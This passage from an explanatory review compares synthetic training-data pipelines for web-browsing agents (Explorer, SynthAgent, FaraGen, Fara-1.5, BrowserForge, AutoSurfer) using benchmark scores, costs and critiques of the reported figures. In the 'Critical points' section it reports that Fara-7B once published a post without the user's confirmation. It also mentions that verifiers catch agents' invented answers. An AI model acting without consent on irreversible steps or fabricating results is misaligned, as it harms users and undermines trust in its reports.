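Screenshots helped too. When the researchers replaced Phi-3.5V with Phi-3-mini, a related model that takes only text, full task success fell from 18.1% to 13.3%, or from 15 tasks to 11, and the step success rate fell from 44.0% to 36.6%. Since these are two different models, the missing images may not explain the whole drop. The text-only agent still completed far more tasks than the 2 Phi-3.5V completed before training, so much of the small model's gain doesn't seem to depend on screenshots. This experiment held the data fixed, so it doesn't directly test the claim about scale.

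### Where the agents failed

Pahuja and colleagues examined 20 random failures on Mind2Web-Live and sorted them into five types:

- The agent took actions unrelated to the task. This was the most common type.
- It met only some of the requirements, for instance by finding women's clothes in the right size but the wrong colour.
- It failed to operate a valid element on the page.
- It took the correct action, but the website didn't respond.
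- It never reached the right website, because it gave a wrong address or failed to find the site with a search engine.

Twenty cases are too few to estimate how common each type of error is, and they all come from agents trained on the full 30,000 trajectories, so they can't show which errors more data would reduce. The errors are consistent with some known features of the Explorer dataset. Task descriptions that don't explain a session's first clicks, as in the Amazon example, could teach an agent to wander. The pipeline also adjusts each task to match what the session found, so the training data contain few cases of an agent rejecting a product for being the wrong colour and looking for another.

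If those explanations are right, better-matched descriptions might fix the problem, but more trajectories of the same kind would not. The failures to reach the right website may be simpler to fix, by adding more sessions that start from a search engine. Most sessions in the dataset begin on the site where the task takes place, so the agents got little practice at finding it.

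## A critical re-test and reuse in Microsoft's Fara models

Two later projects exposed the same weakness in the Explorer pipeline. In *SynthAgent*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the pipeline and found that training on its data made a web agent worse. Microsoft's Fara team used the exploration step to generate tasks, but trained its agent on new attempts at those tasks instead of on the exploration sessions.

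### The SynthAgent re-test

Wang and colleagues, at UNC-Chapel Hill, Purdue and Microsoft, wanted to adapt an agent to a particular website without human demonstrations. They used five WebArena sites: a shop, a content management system, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. They ran their own method, the Explorer method and two others with GPT-4.1, generating up to 500 trajectories per site with each method. They then fine-tuned a separate Qwen2.5-VL-7B model on each method's data from all five sites and tested each model on 226 tasks.

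| Training data | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer method | 4.44% | 10 |
| Self-Instruct (a model invents tasks from a few examples) | 11.50% | 26 |
| OS-Genesis (a model infers tasks from random clicks) | 13.27% | 30 |
| SynthAgent without task changes or cleaning | 15.93% | 36 |
| SynthAgent | 20.80% | 47 |

Wang and colleagues list the untrained model at 8.80%, so by these figures the Explorer data halved its success rate.

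Their explanation is that the Explorer method keeps changing the task during a session. The early clicks then belong to a task that no longer exists, like the click on "Today's Deals" in the Amazon example. Each change can also add details that take more steps to satisfy. In the re-test, most runs reached the 30-step limit before finishing. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the quality of the data out of 100:

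| | Explorer method | SynthAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Task changes per run | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Runs over the step limit | 68.3% | 6.3% |
| Average steps | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| Task quality | 73.1 | 72.6 |
| Trajectory quality | 36.4 | 82.6 |
| Cost per trajectory | $0.22 | $0.13 |

The Explorer method's task descriptions were as good as SynthAgent's, but its recorded actions were much worse examples of how to carry them out.

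SynthAgent starts with a more specific task. A model groups a page's elements by function, such as search or account settings, tries up to two from each group, and proposes a task based on what happened. An agent then attempts the task. The system changes the task only if it mentions something the page lacks, it omits a necessary detail, or the agent has stalled. In one example, the task was to find the cheapest vitamin supplement, but the agent couldn't reach the right category, so the system changed the task to finding the cheapest product in the broader health and household category.

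After the session, a model reads the whole trajectory and removes steps that don't serve the final task. In one case, an agent had spent 19 steps on a sorting menu that didn't work, and the cleaned version kept only the 9 useful steps. Cleaning explains only part of SynthAgent's lead, because even without cleaning or task changes, an agent trained on its data completed 36 tasks, compared with 10 for the Explorer method.

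Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues, including Yu Su and Boyu Gou from the Explorer project, introduced it in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and warned that earlier results had overstated several web agents' abilities. Their automatic judge, WebJudge, identifies a task's key requirements and the most relevant screenshots before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

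Averaged over three judges, the agent trained on Explorer-style data succeeded on 8.44% of these tasks and SynthAgent's agent on 23.56%. The scores depended heavily on the judge. SynthAgent's agent scored 15.67% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 31.67% with GPT-4.1, which had generated its training data.

### How far the criticism reaches

Wang and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of a competing method. They adapted the released code with what they describe as minimal changes and inspected trajectories to rule out an implementation error. Their runs still look very different from the originals.

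The trajectories in the Explorer dataset average 7.7 steps, and none has more than 12. Part of the difference is that this average covers only sessions the verifier accepted. But the original pipeline probably also had a much lower step limit, which would have left the refiner less room to add requirements. Wang and colleagues added support for logging in, whereas the original pipeline stops when a site asks for a login.

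Their own figures aren't quite consistent either. If 68.3% of runs used all 30 steps, those runs alone would bring the average to 20.5, leaving no steps for the others. Perhaps some steps counted towards the limit but were not saved.

A more important uncertainty is whether they removed failed runs before training. The original pipeline keeps only trajectories that its verifier accepts, but the description of the reimplementation doesn't mention this step. A GPT-4.1 judge rated only 30.5% of the Explorer-style runs complete, so without filtering, the agent would have learned mostly from unfinished sessions. Filtering would have left it with at most about 760 trajectories, far fewer than SynthAgent's agent had.

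The drop below the untrained model is also less certain than it looks, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. The untrained model's 9.43% on the forum doesn't match any whole number of the test's 26 forum tasks, but it does match 10 out of 106, perhaps from the full benchmark of 812 tasks. Its Online-Mind2Web percentages don't match whole numbers of the 300 tasks either. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, because those scores fit the same 226 tasks.

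The re-test also used the pipeline for a different purpose, to generate tasks from only five sites. GPT-5.1 rated the diversity of the Explorer-style tasks at 46 out of 100, compared with 82 for SynthAgent. That is a weakness for anyone who wants 500 tasks from one site, because every session starts from the same homepage. But the test couldn't measure the variety that the Explorer dataset gets from its 49,000 addresses.

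The re-test is good evidence against running the Explorer pipeline hundreds of times on one site with a long step limit. It is weaker evidence about the original dataset, which improved the agents that Pahuja and colleagues trained on it. Both versions have early actions that don't match the final task, but the original sessions were shorter, so they could contain fewer such actions.

### Fara-7B: explore first, then solve the task again

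Fara-7B is a small web agent that Microsoft released in November 2025. Three of the Explorer authors, Ahmed Awadallah, Corby Rosset and Spencer Whitehead, also worked on it. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) describe FaraGen, a data pipeline that produced 145,603 trajectories on about 70,000 websites.

About 67% of the training tasks come from Explorer-style exploration, starting from randomly chosen websites. FaraGen then gives each finished task to a separate pair of agents, which solve it from the beginning. The Orchestrator makes a plan and checks every action for problems such as loops, while the WebSurfer operates the browser. Fara-7B learns from the WebSurfer's actions.

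This avoids the main problem in the SynthAgent re-test, because the solving agents know the final task from their first click. The disadvantage is that they can fail at a task even if the exploring model managed it. Their success rate depended heavily on where the task came from:

| Source of task | Attempts verified as successful | Average actions | Trajectories used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, ClueWeb22 sites | 43% | 5.1 | 80,800 |
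| Exploration, Tranco sites | 16% | 6.2 | 20,700 |
| Targeted: buying one item | 9% | 10.2 | 3,600 |
| Targeted: restaurants | 31% | 23.0 | 4,400 |
| Targeted: hotels | 13% | 28.2 | 3,600 |
| Targeted: lists of 3–7 items to buy | 21% | 50.6 | 1,700 |

A model wrote the targeted tasks, each of a chosen kind, for suitable web pages. They make up about 28% of the training tasks, and variations on existing tasks account for the remaining 5% or so. Exploration produced many more trajectories, but they were much shorter. Awadallah and colleagues conclude that automatic methods must improve at creating complex tasks.

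The Tranco result matters for the Explorer dataset because nearly all of its starting addresses came from that list. About 40% of the Tranco addresses in FaraGen were corporate pages, which offer little to do, compared with about 12% in ClueWeb22, a research collection of web pages. But most of the lost attempts ended in errors during solving, so technical problems may explain more of the difference than corporate pages do.

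#### Checking and cost

Three verifiers check each attempt. The first checks the text record to see whether the actions and answer fit the task. The second generates a list of criteria and requires the attempt to score at least 80% on them. The third checks the most relevant screenshots for evidence, which helps catch invented answers.

The verifiers' judgments matched humans' 83.3% of the time, only slightly better than the Explorer verifier's 81%. Their false positive rate was 16.7%, compared with 25% for the Explorer verifier. Adding verifiers may therefore have reduced the number of bad examples, but many probably remain.

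Awadallah and colleagues estimate a cost of about $1 per trajectory, compared with 28 cents for the Explorer pipeline. Nearly all of that goes to the two solving agents, while the verifiers cost only about 5 cents. The estimate comes from 600 trajectories averaging 19 steps, but the whole dataset averages 6.9, so a typical exploration task may cost less. However, the estimate doesn't appear to include failed attempts, which outnumber the successes in every row of the table.

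#### Critical points

FaraGen also has a clearer rule for when to stop. It stops the agent at critical points, when the agent is about to use personal information in a transaction, communicate on the user's behalf, or do something hard to reverse. The Orchestrator then disables every action except stopping, and the WebSurfer explains why it can't continue. Fara-7B learns from this to hand control back to the user, whereas the Explorer trajectories end at the checkout.

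In a test of 23 tasks on replicas of real websites, Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19. In two of the four failures, the agent only marked an email as read, and in another it liked a post, as the user had requested. In the fourth, it published a post without confirmation. The test is small, and Awadallah and colleagues warn that the agent may behave unpredictably after a critical point because it has almost no training examples from there.

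#### Scores

Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager according to the benchmark's automatic judge, but 62% according to human judges from Browserbase, a company whose hosted browsers the researchers also used in their tests. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 34.1%, about the same as an agent using GPT-4o (34.6%). An agent can look quite reliable on one benchmark and fail about two-thirds of the tasks on another, much as *An Illusion of Progress?* warned.

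Online-Mind2Web has limitations too. Awadallah and colleagues point out that about a quarter of its instructions only require the agent to "browse", "find" or "view" something, and that only three tasks involve flights.

### Fara-1.5: less exploration and simulated websites

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses exploration only as preparation for writing tasks. A model explores each site once and summarizes its content and features, and the system saves the summary for reuse. Another model then writes tasks from the summary, varying their difficulty, phrasing and purpose, instead of developing each task click by click as before. Some older exploration tasks may remain in the training data, since the project's running total includes data from the first FaraGen.

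A single agent based on GPT-5.4 replaces the Orchestrator and WebSurfer. It solved 83% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 67% for the earlier pair. A new verifier rejects trajectories with loops or too many unnecessary actions. Its purpose is similar to that of SynthAgent's cleaning, but it discards the whole trajectory instead of editing it.

The other major addition is a set of six simulated websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent built them from recordings of people using similar sites, then fixed faults over several rounds of human review. Web agents can log in, send messages and complete bookings on these sites without affecting anyone. For tasks that change something, a judge compares the site's database before and after the session, so it doesn't have to rely on screenshots alone.

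Examples from these sites, which neither Explorer nor the first FaraGen could safely collect, make up 12.8% of the training data. On new tasks from the six sites, Fara-7B succeeded 18.8% of the time and Fara-1.5's 9B model 71.8%. The 9B model did better partly because it had trained on the same sites. Unlike Fara-7B, the new models learn to take an irreversible step after the user has approved it.

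#### Better data or a better base model?

On Online-Mind2Web, the 4B, 9B and 27B versions of Fara-1.5 scored 57.3%, 63.4% and 72.3%. They also started from a newer family of models, Qwen3.5. In *Fara1.5*, the project's web page, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues credit the stronger base models with part of the improvement. Tang and colleagues tested the base models without further training, which gives a rough idea of how large that part is:

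| Model | Base model | Online-Mind2Web | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | – | 22.0% | Tang and colleagues |
| Fara-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.1% | Awadallah and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | – | 29.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| BrowserForge-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 38.0% | Tang and colleagues |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 63.4% | Awadallah and colleagues |

The newer base model scores about 7 points higher than the older one before training, while Fara-1.5's 9B model scores about 29 points higher than Fara-7B. So most of the improvement seems to come from the training, although a better base model may also learn more from the same examples.

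BrowserForge-9B supports this conclusion, since it has the same base model as Fara-1.5's 9B version but scores 25 points lower. However, Tang and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task while the Fara team allowed 100, and the two teams used different versions of the automatic judge. The Fara-1.5 training set was also about ten times as large, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from better examples and how much from more examples.

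A smaller experiment in the Fara-1.5 paper keeps the base model fixed. The researchers built replicas of four websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and tested agents on the real sites. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on a little data from unrelated sites succeeded on 73.4% of the tasks. Adding trajectories from the replicas raised this to 83.4%, and the full Fara-1.5 training data raised it to 89.8%. Training on the replicas therefore improved performance on the real sites, but the high starting score suggests that the base model needed little training for many of these tasks.

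Comparisons with commercial agents depend on how the agents are scored. The Fara team lists Yutori's Navigator at 64.7% on Online-Mind2Web, below the team's own 27B model, while Tang and colleagues list it at 78.7%. The higher figure may come from human judges, since the Fara team took the lower one from the leaderboard's automatic results.

Microsoft published the Fara-1.5 model weights in July 2026 under the MIT licence, so other researchers can at least test these agents for themselves.

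### More websites, or more of each website

BrowserForge follows Explorer's strategy of visiting many sites and extends it to about 200,000. Tang and colleagues trained a 4B model on 200,000 filtered steps and raised its Online-Mind2Web score from 25.7% to 33.3%. When they trained it on unfiltered trajectories, it scored only 24.0%, about five tasks below the untrained model. That gap is too small to prove that the data did harm, but the training clearly didn't help. The unfiltered result makes the poor result in the SynthAgent re-test more plausible, especially if Wang and colleagues left failed runs in the data.

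*AutoSurfer* instead tries to cover each site thoroughly. It keeps a queue of pages to visit, opens menus to find hidden functions, skips functions it has already found elsewhere, and samples only a few items from long lists. A second agent then attempts each task again, using the exploration record as a hint. On the forum site, the success rate was 11.5% after training on the exploration records alone and 34.6% after training on the second attempts, although the test had only 26 tasks. *AutoSurfer* also reports higher scores than Explorer, but its Explorer scores for each site are identical to those of Wang and colleagues and were probably copied from them, so the comparison does not independently confirm the SynthAgent re-test.
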